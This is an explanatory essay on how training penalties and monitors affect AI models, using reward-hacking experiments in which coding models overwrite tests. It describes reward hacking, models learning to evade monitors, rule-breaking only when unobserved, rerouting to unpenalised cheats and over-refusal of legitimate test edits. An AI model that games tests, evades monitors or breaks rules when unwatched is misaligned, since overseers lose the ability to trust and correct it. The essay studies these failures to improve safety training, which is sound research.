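# Do Training-Time Prohibitions Remove, Suppress or Reroute Model Behaviour?

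## What is a training-time prohibition, and how can it turn out?

A training-time prohibition is any training signal that developers use to try to stop an AI model from doing a specified thing. Chat assistants decline to give instructions for making nerve gas, and coding assistants mostly don't tamper with the tests that grade their work, because developers trained them not to. Developers usually judge a prohibition by how often the model still does the forbidden thing, and that rate often falls a long way. But several different changes in the model could cause the same fall, and which one occurred matters when someone gives the model a new kind of task or trains it further.

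Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a version of the coding case in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems. An answer earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests. But the model's code could overwrite the function that ran the tests and collect the 3 points without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. On the standard set of problems, the model ended up doing this in every run without a safeguard, though nobody prompted it to. Suppose the developers now forbid overwriting the tests.

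### Where a ban can enter

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large amount of text. Developers add most prohibitions later, in post-training, when the model has usually already learned a good deal about the forbidden behaviour. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every stage of a family of open models. The models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, and then long documents. For the largest model, these stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

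Post-training generally starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. At this stage, refusal examples teach the model a ban. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides each refusal example into a refusal statement, such as "I can't help with that", and the reason for refusing. For the coding model, an example might show a user demanding a passing grade by any means, and an answer that declines to change the tests and explains why.

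The next method is training on preferences, and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the two usual routes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that this second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a second model, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. To forbid overwriting, developers would pair an honest attempt with one that overwrites the tests and mark the second as rejected. The pair doesn't identify what was wrong with the rejected answer, so the model may learn to avoid the overwriting or only something that tends to accompany it.

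The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring rule rewards them. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, contrasts this with preference training by who does the judging: there a learned judge, here often a program such as a unit test. A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each problem the model writes a group of *G* answers, 16 in the experiment by Wong and colleagues. The algorithm then gives each answer an "advantage", which is its own reward minus the average reward of its group:

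$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) sets out. This changes the size of an advantage but not its sign. Wong and colleagues kept the division, while Ettinger and colleagues dropped it because it inflates the advantages on questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

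In an invented group of 16 answers scored with the rewards above, four solve the problem (3.5 points each), one overwrites the tests (also 3.5), and eleven compile but fail (0.5 each). The mean is about 1.44, so overwriting gets an advantage of about +2.06, the same as an honest solution. A 3-point penalty for overwriting lowers the mean to 1.25 and gives the overwriting answer an advantage of −0.75, the same as an honest failure. This removes the incentive to cheat, but training still discourages cheating no more than failing. Doubling the penalty lowers the overwriting answer's advantage to about −3.56, while an honest failure gets about −0.56.

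The formula also means that if every answer in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A penalty therefore directly affects a behaviour, such as a form of cheating, only when the model produces it in training and other answers in the same group score differently.

Developers also need a way to detect the overwriting. They usually use a monitor, a model or classifier that flags unwanted behaviour during training. They can give a flagged answer a negative reward, or they can use screening, which means dropping the answer from training so that it gets neither reward nor punishment. They can also set an explicit constraint, such as a limit of one flagged answer in a thousand, and the algorithm raises the weight of the penalty for as long as the model exceeds that limit.

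Unlike the other prohibitions, data filtering works by leaving a signal out. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which nobody ever gave check. When these models first faced a check, they ranked the move actually played as the top legal reply in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on the full data. They were much worse at recognising that other moves had become illegal. The models had still learned from the remaining games a good part of what the filter was supposed to withhold.

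An instruction in the prompt, such as "do not modify the test file", changes the model's input but not its weights, so it is not a training-time prohibition. Some of the most carefully counted cases of test cheating involve such instructions. These cases help in deciding what to count, but are much less useful for learning what training does.

### Five outcomes

Developers hope for removal, in which the model no longer tends towards the prohibited behaviour in any setting tested, and further training does not bring it back faster than in a model that never had it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets much the same standard for dangerous capabilities, under which restoring one should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never developed it. Training might remove a model's inclination to overwrite tests, but hardly its ability,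 since any competent programmer can redefine a function. To check whether the inclination was gone, researchers would put the model back into the flawed environment with no penalty and count the training steps until overwriting returned.

A model suspected of hiding a skill should be compared with one that had the same general training but never learned the behaviour. Marosi and Antal found that when chess models never trained on replies to check were later given that training, they reached a set level with 3.1–7.5% of the tokens that a fresh network needed, even counting the warm-up steps. Almost any well-trained model will therefore look as though it had been hiding the skill if it is compared with a fresh network.

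On that comparison, many apparent removals turn out to be suppression, where the behaviour stops showing but the tendency or ability behind it remains and can return. Marosi and Antal used several methods to try to remove a skill from chess models that had learned to answer checks. Never-taught models starting from the same score needed 5–20 times more tokens to reach the target than these models did. The suppression was especially easy to undo after one method, which trains a model directly away from the right answers. When ordinary training resumed, with no examples of the skill in it, the models' score for keeping the king safe rose to 0.81–0.91 (out of 1) within 12 steps, while never-taught models' scores moved by less than 0.03. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports a similar result for image classifiers. It covers twelve methods for making a model forget a class of images, and most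 of the approximate ones only suppressed it, which measures based on the model's outputs could not show.

A fast return of the prohibited behaviour is good evidence of suppression, but a developer deciding whether to ship the model has less reason to rely on a slow return.

Slow relearning is weaker evidence of removal, because a model may also relearn slowly when it first has to undo a strong push in the other direction. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found both kinds of slow relearning in networks that learned an artificial grammar and then trained on data without some of its rules. At first, the networks could relearn most of the deleted rules much faster than from scratch, but this advantage disappeared after long fine-tuning. The simplest rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, however long the fine-tuning had lasted, because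 the networks first had to undo the suppression.

Context-bound compliance means that the prohibition holds in settings like those of training and fails in others. The coding model might leave the tests alone in short exercises but overwrite them in a large software project. Developers can detect this only by measuring the rate in new settings. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of one set of short programming problems and on 76% of a comparable set drawn from real software projects. The experiment did not test a training-time ban, and the models date from 2025. Still, a developer who relied on the short problems alone would have greatly underestimated cheating on the others.

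In rerouting, the forbidden behaviour becomes less common while another behaviour that serves the same purpose becomes more common. AI safety researchers call the substitute the "nearest unblocked strategy". Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, show why it must be measured separately. They gave coding agents 20 small tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification, and told them not to modify the test file. GPT-5.6 Sol never edited the file in 120 attempts, but in 103 of them it rewrote its solution to satisfy the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 did neither, a difference that counting edits to the test file would miss.

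That experiment banned the edits in the prompt and took no measurements without the ban, so it does not establish that the ban caused the rewriting. To establish that, researchers need to measure the rates of both the edits and the rewriting before and after the prohibition. Asking the model what it would do cannot replace these measurements. GPT-5.6 had rejected the improper option in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it.

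Overgeneralisation is the opposite failure, in which the prohibition spreads to harmless cases. For example, a user asks the coding model to correct an outdated test, and the model refuses because the request involves changing a test. The evidence comes mostly from refusal training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that, with refusal examples added to SFT, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resisted toxic prompts more than 90% of the time but also refused more than 20% of prompts that only looked toxic. It attributes this to training on one prompt also changing the model's answers to similar prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* attributes over-refusal partly to the stock refusal statement itself.

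Researchers measure this with harmless requests that contain alarming words. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) names XSTest and OR-Bench as two sets of such requests. The equivalent for the coding model would be a set of tasks that consist of editing the tests.

### Why a lower rate is not enough

If overwriting fell from 40% of answers to 1% after the prohibition, the drop would be consistent with any of the five outcomes. The table shows what the other measurements would look like in the simplest case of each outcome.

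| Outcome | Overwriting in training-like tasks | Overwriting in new settings | Other ways of cheating | Return under further training | Refusals of legitimate test edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Low | Low | No rise | No faster than in a model that never had it | No rise |
| Suppression | Low | Low | No rise | Fast | No rise |
| Context-bound compliance | Low | High | No rise | Does not decide it | No rise |
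| Rerouting | Low | Low or high | Rise | Does not decide it | No rise |
| Overgeneralisation | Low | Low | No rise | Does not decide it | Rise |

Developers most often report the first column, which has the same entry in every row. Real cases can also combine outcomes from different rows. For example, a single penalty could lead a model to stop overwriting tests, adopt a different cheat and refuse honest maintenance work.

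Even the first column depends on how the behaviour is counted. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team, describes a penalty on shortcuts such as looking up the published fix for a bug. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that triggered the monitor fell from 37.76% to 1.31% on average, and the share that passed the tests without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. This rise makes it unlikely that the model simply stopped trying. But the team counted shortcuts with the same kind of monitor it had trained the model against, so an attempt that passed the tests using a shortcut the monitor missed would count as a success. The team evidently expected new shortcuts, because it kept reviewing attempts during training and adding recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list.

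Wong and colleagues could check their monitors against labels that directly recorded whether an answer had exploited the hole. In many runs the model learned to evade the monitor, so fewer flags in those runs would have meant only that the monitor was catching fewer exploits.

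## Why might a penalty redirect behaviour instead of ending it?

A penalty on overwriting tests makes that cheat less rewarding, but the model can still earn the 3 points by making the tests pass in any other way. Whether it then turns to honest work or to another cheat depends on which earns more reward and which it tries during training.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, gives the general argument. Suppose a system picks the option it ranks highest, X. Its developers dislike X, so they add a penalty P that they think covers everything in X. The system may then pick X′, the option most similar to X that doesn't trigger P.

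The entry's example is an imaginary AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that, and it moves on to cocaine. They penalise the other prohibited drugs, and it considers developing a new one. They penalise drugging people by force, and it looks for someone else to do the drugging. After a few more patches, the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish and the problem seems solved. Then it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it notices that it could produce the same effect by altering people's brains directly.

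In symbols, the system maximises some function $U_i$ in round $i$, and the developers respond to what they see by subtracting a penalty:

$$U_{i+1}(x) = U_i(x) - P_i(x)$$

The penalty $P_i(x)$ is large for options inside the category the developers described and zero for all others. Options outside the category keep their old values, so the highest-valued of them now ranks first. Bad behaviour often drops for a while after a patch because the system hasn't yet found the next bad option, so a low rate at that point is no evidence against the argument.

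The subtraction only shows that the system will take the next *best* option. That option will be the *nearest* one to X only if options that resemble X share whatever made X score well. This seems plausible for test overwriting, since any trick that makes the tests pass earns the full 3.5 points every time, while an honest attempt earns them only when it works. But if the environment had only one loophole, the next best option would be honest work, and the penalty would work as the developers intended.

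Arbital describes conditions under which to expect a penalty to redirect behaviour. One is that the domain is too rich for anyone to list every behaviour similar to the forbidden one. In noughts and crosses, developers could forbid the centre square and check that no other square plays the same role, but nobody can do this for all possible programs. Another is that the developers have no exact test of what they want. A chess program doesn't need endless patches because it can recognise a won position. The coding model's tests accept working code, but they also accept code that has replaced the tests. Both conditions hold for most of the work people now give language models.

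The disputed assumption is that the system searches for whatever satisfies its criterion, so blocking one answer sends it to another. In the discussion below the entry, a commenter, Paul, largely accepted the argument but doubted that anyone would build a system to maximise something while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because such a design "looks totally doomed". The reply was that advanced agents would probably end up maximising something over a rich space anyway. Paul's forecast of what people would build looks too optimistic. A reward for passing tests, minus a penalty for whatever a monitor flags, is very close to the design he dismissed, and the Qwen team's growing list of shortcuts is an example of such ad hoc patching.

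A better objection is that a network developers adjust using reward need not have reward as its goal. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not the "optimization target" of a trained network, because it reinforces whatever computations led to it, and these may amount to habits or to quite different goals. On this view, a model that has learned to leave tests alone might keep doing so without looking for another loophole.

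The evidence on whether training produces reward-seeking models is mixed. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė et al., 2026) cites a study of OpenAI's o3 during a training run without safety training, in which the model increasingly put the grader's judgement ahead of what users or developers intended. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce an effect of this kind, reported by Apollo Research and OpenAI, in the open model Olmo 3, where it did not appear. The method takes copies of a model saved at different points in reinforcement learning, uses synthetic documents to teach each copy what its grader likes and what another authority, such as its users, likes, and then compares whom each copy prefers to please.

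Turner's objection weakens the argument as a forecast of what a finished model will do in a new situation. It weakens the argument about training much less, because there the algorithm does the searching. If one attempt in a thousand uses an unpenalised cheat, GRPO makes that cheat more common, whether or not the model represents a score. But this search can only strengthen behaviour the model already sometimes produces, so the "nearest" cheat should mean the one the model is most likely to produce by chance, which may not look much like the old one.

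Another reply is that the system could learn the general rule behind the individual penalties. After penalties for overwriting the test function, deleting the test file and changing the expected outputs, a good learner might stop tampering with the grading altogether, including by a fourth method that nobody had thought to penalise. People learn this way from a few reprimands, and neural networks do generalise beyond their training examples.

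Arbital argues that this is unlikely to work because human categories are more complicated than they feel. The word "poisonous" covers a set of molecules with a very irregular boundary, which a list of examples is unlikely to pin down. I think this is the weaker half of the case against the proposal, because language models already have a good grasp of words like "poisonous" and "cheating" when post-training begins.

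The harder problem is that the same penalties fit two rules, "don't tamper with the grading" and "don't do what the monitor flags". Every penalised example breaks both rules, so the examples alone can't teach the model which one its developers meant.

### What an imperfect monitor makes worthwhile

How far apart the two lessons are depends on how much the monitor misses. Wong and colleagues' reward scheme allows a worked example, with a penalty of 3 points for a flagged answer. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of cheats. A cheat earns 0.5 points when caught and 3.5 when missed:

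$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time gets an average reward of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, the average falls by 0.3 to 1.25, which is still more than the 0.8 for a dishonest attempt. Wong and colleagues report the totals of 0.8 and about 1.25, but the steps here are a reconstruction. They say the false alarms affect correct attempts, but the total is 1.25 only if the monitor wrongly flags failed honest attempts at the same rate.

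If only the detection rate changes, cheating pays again once the monitor catches fewer than 75% of cheats. More generally, let $B$ be the bonus for passing, $F$ the penalty, $s$ the share of honest attempts that succeed, $p$ the share of cheats that the monitor catches and $f$ the share of honest attempts that it wrongly flags. Cheating pays better whenever

$$(1 - s)B > (p - f)F$$

The left side is what cheating gains over honest work before any penalty, and the right side is the extra penalty cheating brings. In the simulations by Wong and colleagues, a less accurate monitor misses more cheating and also flags more honest work. Cheating and honest work then earn the same at 82.5% accuracy. At 70% accuracy, a cheat would earn 1.4 points and an honest attempt only 0.65.

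The solve rate matters about as much as the monitor. With false alarms at 10%, the monitor must catch 90% of cheats to remove the incentive to cheat if the model solves 20% of its problems, but only 61% if it solves 49%. These were the model's starting solve rates on the hardest and easiest problem sets in the experiment, and training on the easier set did produce less cheating. Raising the penalty also helps. At 6 points, the incentive disappears once detection passes 42.5%, but each false alarm takes twice as much reward from an honest attempt. No penalty will work if the monitor flags honest answers as often as cheats.

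The detection rate also depends on how the model cheats, which the reasoning so far has ignored. Suppose 14 cheats in 15 take a common form, which the monitor catches 95% of the time, and the other takes a rare form, which it catches 20% of the time. The monitor still catches 90% overall. But the common form earns 0.65 points on average and the rare form earns 2.9, more than twice as much as honest work. Training will favour the rare form, and as it spreads, the overall detection rate will fall towards 20%. The developers' 90% measurement was correct only for the mix of cheats that the model produced before the penalty.

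Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the same incentives for agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. When violations earn more reward than compliance even after penalties, training can favour agents that treat safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what the developers want. It can also favour motivated reasoning, even if nobody scores the reasoning. On this analysis, more training can make an agent less safe, because the agent gets better at avoiding detection. A better monitor helps, but developers have to keep it ahead of the agent's ability to evade it.

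Baum and colleagues argue that a penalty can fail to prevent a violation even when detection is certain. Someone who accepts a norm against breaking a confidence doesn't treat closing a deal as a reason to break it. A reward can only penalise breaking it, and a large enough gain will outweigh the penalty. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model in environments that it could exploit for reward. When a visible grader then rewarded answering, the model answered 29% of the harmful requests that it had been trained to refuse, up from 0.7% before this training.

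Their other point is that training can favour an agent that breaks a rule only when nobody would notice. Suppose an email agent must keep messages private while it negotiates a deal, and the deal has stalled. One version of the agent always keeps the messages private, while another leaks them if nobody would notice. When someone would notice a leak, both versions keep the messages private and earn the same reward. When a reviewer scores the episode but misses the leak, the second version closes the deal and earns more. When nobody scores the episode, training has no effect on either version. The reward therefore never favours the version that always complies over the one that leaks selectively.

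Developers can stage situations in which the agent seems to be unobserved and penalise any leak they find. Baum and colleagues reply that this only adds to the situations in which someone would notice a leak, and that the agent may learn to tell staged situations from real ones. Their reasoning is logically correct, but its practical importance depends on how well a given model can tell the two apart, which researchers can at least partly measure.

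The argument concerns which policy (the rule by which a model chooses its actions) the reward favours, and a training run may produce a different one. Baum and colleagues accept that a bias towards simple solutions would favour the policy that always complies, since it doesn't need to detect whether it is being monitored. They also say that the size of the effect depends on how strongly training rewards finishing the task and how often the task can be finished only through an unnoticed violation. The inequality above is consistent with this, because as the honest success rate $s$ approaches 1, the gain from cheating disappears and even a poor monitor is enough to deter it.

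Rewarding task success can increase violations even when there is no monitor to evade. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained agents on tasks where breaking a restriction could increase their reward. After training, an agent working with a limited resource did more genuine work both with and without permission to use the resource, but violations that increased its reward also rose sharply when it lacked permission. On a repair task, the agent's reported score approached the maximum while its actual repairs got worse. Some violations appeared on tasks where the untrained model had shown none, although the rates are based on only 48 attempts per context.

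### Setting a limit instead of a price

An explicit constraint saves developers from having to guess the right penalty. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An agent moves from state to state by choosing actions, and each action brings a reward and a cost. The policy should earn as much reward as it can while its expected cost stays within a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

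Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, and $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost. For the coding model, the cost could be 1 for each flagged answer, and the limit could be 0.001 per answer.

The most common algorithms turn the limit back into a penalty. They train the policy to maximise $J - \lambda J_C$, and after each round they adjust $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, by a step of size $K$:

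$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + K(J_C - d)\bigr)$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. For this reason, Baum and colleagues think their argument covers Safe RLHF, a method that trains language models with harmlessness as an explicit constraint. Under a strict ordering, no amount of task reward could make up for a violation. But practical methods follow such an ordering only within a tolerance, and even a method that followed it perfectly would count only violations somebody noticed.

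A penalty multiplier that is adjusted during training can also fail to settle. Suppose a policy makes one decision, $x$, which is either 0 or 1. The reward and the penalised quantity both equal $x$, and the limit on the penalised quantity is 0.2. The multiplier, $\lambda$, starts at 0 and is updated with a step size of 0.5. The policy maximises $(1 - \lambda)x$, so it chooses 1 when $\lambda < 1$ and 0 when $\lambda > 1$. Assume it also chooses 0 when $\lambda = 1$.

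| Step | Multiplier before | Choice of x | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.3 |

After the first few steps, the policy violates fully once every five steps. Its average cost is exactly 0.2, which meets the limit, but its cost at each step is either 0 or 1. A policy that chose 1 at random a fifth of the time would have an expected cost of 0.2 at every step, but no fixed multiplier makes that policy the only best one. If the multiplier is below 1, the best policy always violates; if it is above 1, the best policy never does; and if it is exactly 1, all policies do equally well. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*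 (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple problem of this kind, in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the desired policy. Its remedy is to give the policy the current multiplier as an input and to keep updating the multiplier while the policy runs.

This matters because a developer releases only one model. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that the standard guarantees apply to a mixture, meaning a policy picked at random from all those that training passed through, so the constraint holds only on average over that pick. In the toy case, a developer who stopped after step 11 would release a policy that never violates the constraint, but stopping one step later would mean releasing one that always does.

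Real policies change gradually, so their swings should be less extreme, but researchers have measured them. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trained simulated robots in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which a robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. With the standard multiplier, the amount of unsafe behaviour oscillated or overshot the limit and settled slowly in most environments. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it reacts late and is still high after the policy has become safe. Updating the multiplier in larger steps shrank and eventually removed the swings, but the robots then earned less reward because the multiplier kept jumping between extremes.

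Stooke and colleagues' fix was a PID controller, borrowed from engineering, which responds to the current error and its rate of change as well as the accumulated error. Responding to the current cost damped most of the swings without much loss of reward, and responding to its rate of change prevented overshoot. Six years later, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID versions still oscillate and need careful tuning. Their own controller, which estimates and cancels disturbances, reduced the rate of violations by up to 74%. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the instability a broadly recognised challenge even for methods with a single multiplier.

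Oscillation isn't inevitable. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proves that two modified algorithms bring the policy itself to an optimum that satisfies the constraint. Most of the measurements come from simulated control tasks, so they are at most weak evidence that a language model's behaviour will swing in the same way, though they are a reason to check several saved copies of the model.

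Even when a constraint holds steadily, it limits only the rate of flagged answers. If that rate stays at one in a thousand and the monitor catches 20% of the cheats, the true rate of cheating is about one in two hundred. If the model has moved to a form of cheating that the monitor catches 1% of the time, the true rate could be one in ten, and the multiplier would not rise because the flagged rate would be the same.

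### When the model never tries the right thing

A penalty can also fail when honest behaviour would earn the most reward, because training can't reinforce an answer that the model never produces. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studied this with text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small grid puzzles that researchers designed in 2017 to expose unsafe behaviour. Each puzzle has an observed reward, which training uses, and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

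In the Absent Supervisor puzzle, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden square. The agent loses observed reward for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score counts the violation either way. The maximum for both is roughly 40. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with GRPO. Before training, all of them did badly on both measures, without the gap that appeared afterwards. After training, two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, while the third stalled. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25.

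Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to failed exploration: the model finds the short path at once and never discovers the safe one. That explanation fits the smaller models better than the largest. The largest model's observed reward was near the maximum, so it had almost stopped losing points in front of the supervisor and had presumably found another route. The remaining gap must then come from crossings with no supervisor present. This would be context-bound compliance, learned directly from a penalty that applied in only some episodes. The largest model's run ended before its behaviour had fully settled, so more training might have changed the result.

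The Boat Race puzzle shows the exploration failure more clearly. The agent should complete laps, but it earns reward for entering arrow squares, and the trained models learned to step back and forth over one of them. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models both ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Completing laps would have earned about 50 on both measures, but the models never completed a lap, so training had no laps to reinforce.

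The researchers tried several fixes. Giving credit for individual steps made no difference in the two puzzles where they tested it. In Absent Supervisor, a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the same result, and a longer record of past moves didn't help. A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the failures, and a larger one made the models incoherent. The models were fairly small and from an older family, and the prompts did not explain the rules, so the results show what reward alone teaches a model that doesn't know what its designers want.

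A third puzzle, Island Navigation, is the closest example of a penalty backfiring. The agent loses one point per step, which should encourage it to reach the goal quickly. Smaller models instead learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode. They seem to have misidentified water as the goal, and because a short failure loses fewer points than a long one, training reinforced the mistake.

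An agent penalised for side effects can learn to undo what it was rewarded for achieving, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose an agent is rewarded for stopping a failing server from losing data, and penalised for every difference between the world and how it would have been without the agent. Saving the data is one such difference, so the agent can collect the reward and then let the data be lost, which cancels the penalty along with the benefit. Penalising differences from the starting state avoids this, but it would also penalise the agent for changes it didn't cause, and so give it a reason to prevent them.

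### When doing nothing is the easiest escape

The simplest way to avoid a penalty is often to stop acting, which Li and Shi (2026) call the inaction trap in *RLVP*. Suppose a model trained with GRPO makes four attempts at a hard task and all of them fail, so the reward for success doesn't distinguish between them. The attempts contain three, two, one and no forbidden actions, at a penalty of 1 each, so their rewards are −3, −2, −1 and 0. Relative to the mean of −1.5, their advantages are −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5. If the fourth attempt avoided violations by doing nothing, training makes doing nothing more likely.

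Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems, penalising each proof step that produced an error and giving no reward for finishing. Success fell to about zero in all three runs. Adding a credit for progress fully prevented the collapse in one run but not in the other two. They argue that a penalty for unproductive steps has the same flaw, because an agent can avoid it by taking no steps at all.

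From this they derive four design rules:

- Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never the absence of progress.
- Keep the reward for the outcome as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that complies with the rule.
- Make sure that the model sometimes produces the compliant action early in training, if necessary by showing it a few examples, and choose a target that it can't game.

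The last rule addresses the Boat Race problem. Li and Shi built a task in which writing to a protected file silently failed unless the agent had first read an access file and requested permission. The untrained model never read the access file, even with the rule in its prompt. Every method that relied on reward alone ended with no successes. Adding a single demonstration raised the success rate on new versions of the task to 100%.

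With all four rules in place, penalties worked well on TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks by typing commands into a real computer system. A 4-billion-parameter model that learned only from outcomes averaged 3.71 destructive actions per attempt, compared with 0.66 when the penalty was added. The penalised model also took about 13 productive actions per attempt instead of about 4, so it hadn't become passive. Both versions rarely succeeded (12.2% without the penalty and 9.7% with it, a difference within the noise), so the result doesn't show what happens when a destructive shortcut would often finish the job. The count of destructive actions also leaves out any damage that the rules don't describe.

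In simulated airline customer service, general rules about procedure, such as confirming before acting, had little to do with what earned reward, and the model soon stopped taking the risky actions altogether. Rules that matched what the task required avoided this collapse but did no better than rewarding outcomes alone. Replacing the fixed rules with the model's own judgement of its behaviour as a training reward was worse still. On the same airline tasks, the model's reward fell to zero, while training on outcomes alone raised it from 0.09 to 0.50.

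Li and Shi chose rules they call outcome-neutral, meaning an agent can complete the task whether or not it obeys them. Breaking such a rule gains the agent little, so the left side of the earlier inequality is close to zero and a modest penalty is enough. Test overwriting is a much harder case because, when the model can't solve a problem, only the forbidden act earns the 3 points.

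## What do models do when a behaviour is penalised in training?

Wong and colleagues tried penalties on this harder case. They ran each version of the coding experiment ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems. They counted a run as a failure if at any point more answers overwrote the tests than solved the problem, or if the rate of correct answers fell below half its starting level.

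The researchers used two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, trained on examples from other tasks. The other was a judge, the much larger model Qwen3 235B, which read each answer alongside a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. They set both monitors to wrongly flag about 5% of honest answers.

With a simple penalty from either monitor, the judge or the probe, most runs still ended in cheating. The models also gained little from the training. With the loophole closed, those trained under the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, and those trained under the probe solved slightly fewer. Models trained without any loophole did far better. In many runs the model learned to cheat without being caught by the monitor, and three judges not used in training also missed much of this cheating.

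### Why random errors did less damage

To test how much a monitor's accuracy matters, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by taking the true label of every answer and flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the labels, to get monitors that were 90%, 70% and 50% accurate. The 90% and 70% monitors prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors whose initial accuracy was the same or higher, and the models trained under them solved at least as many problems. For the 70% monitor this was a low standard, because cheating is still worthwhile for the model at that accuracy and most runs under the real monitors had failed.

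A monitor's random errors do less damage than systematic ones because the model can't learn to exploit them. Suppose a group of answers contains two cheats written in different ways. If the monitor errs at random, it is equally likely to flag either one, so on average they get the same reward. A real monitor misses some kinds of cheat more often than others, and training then favours those kinds, as in the earlier example of the common and rare cheats.

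The simulated monitor isn't usable in practice because it needs the true labels, and anyone who had those wouldn't need a monitor. But the same point held for real judges. Four judges did about equally well on a fixed test before training, and the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. After training, models judged by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the problems, compared with 12.7% for those judged by Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict made Qwen3 235B better and GLM 5.1 worse.

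### How heavy the penalty should be

Heavier penalties reduced cheating. Wong and colleagues measured the monitor's influence by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before cheating took hold. They varied this ratio by setting the penalty's weight to half, one or two times the reward for a correct answer, by flagging more or fewer answers, and by switching between a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, a fixed penalty above a threshold, and screening. The share of runs that failed tended to fall as the ratio rose (*r* = −0.65, where −1 is a perfect negative correlation and 0 is no correlation).

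When penalties were light or rare, the model simply cheated and paid them. It had no need to get past the monitor.

At the other extreme, the monitor supplied so much of the reward that the model mainly learned to satisfy the monitor. Evasion of the probes increased with the ratio, although this correlation was much weaker (magnitude 0.24). With the double-weight penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated, and the model in those runs gave only wrong answers. This resembles the inaction trap, except that the model kept writing code. Wong and colleagues counted these runs as failures because a developer who looked only at the rate of test overwriting would have counted them as successes.

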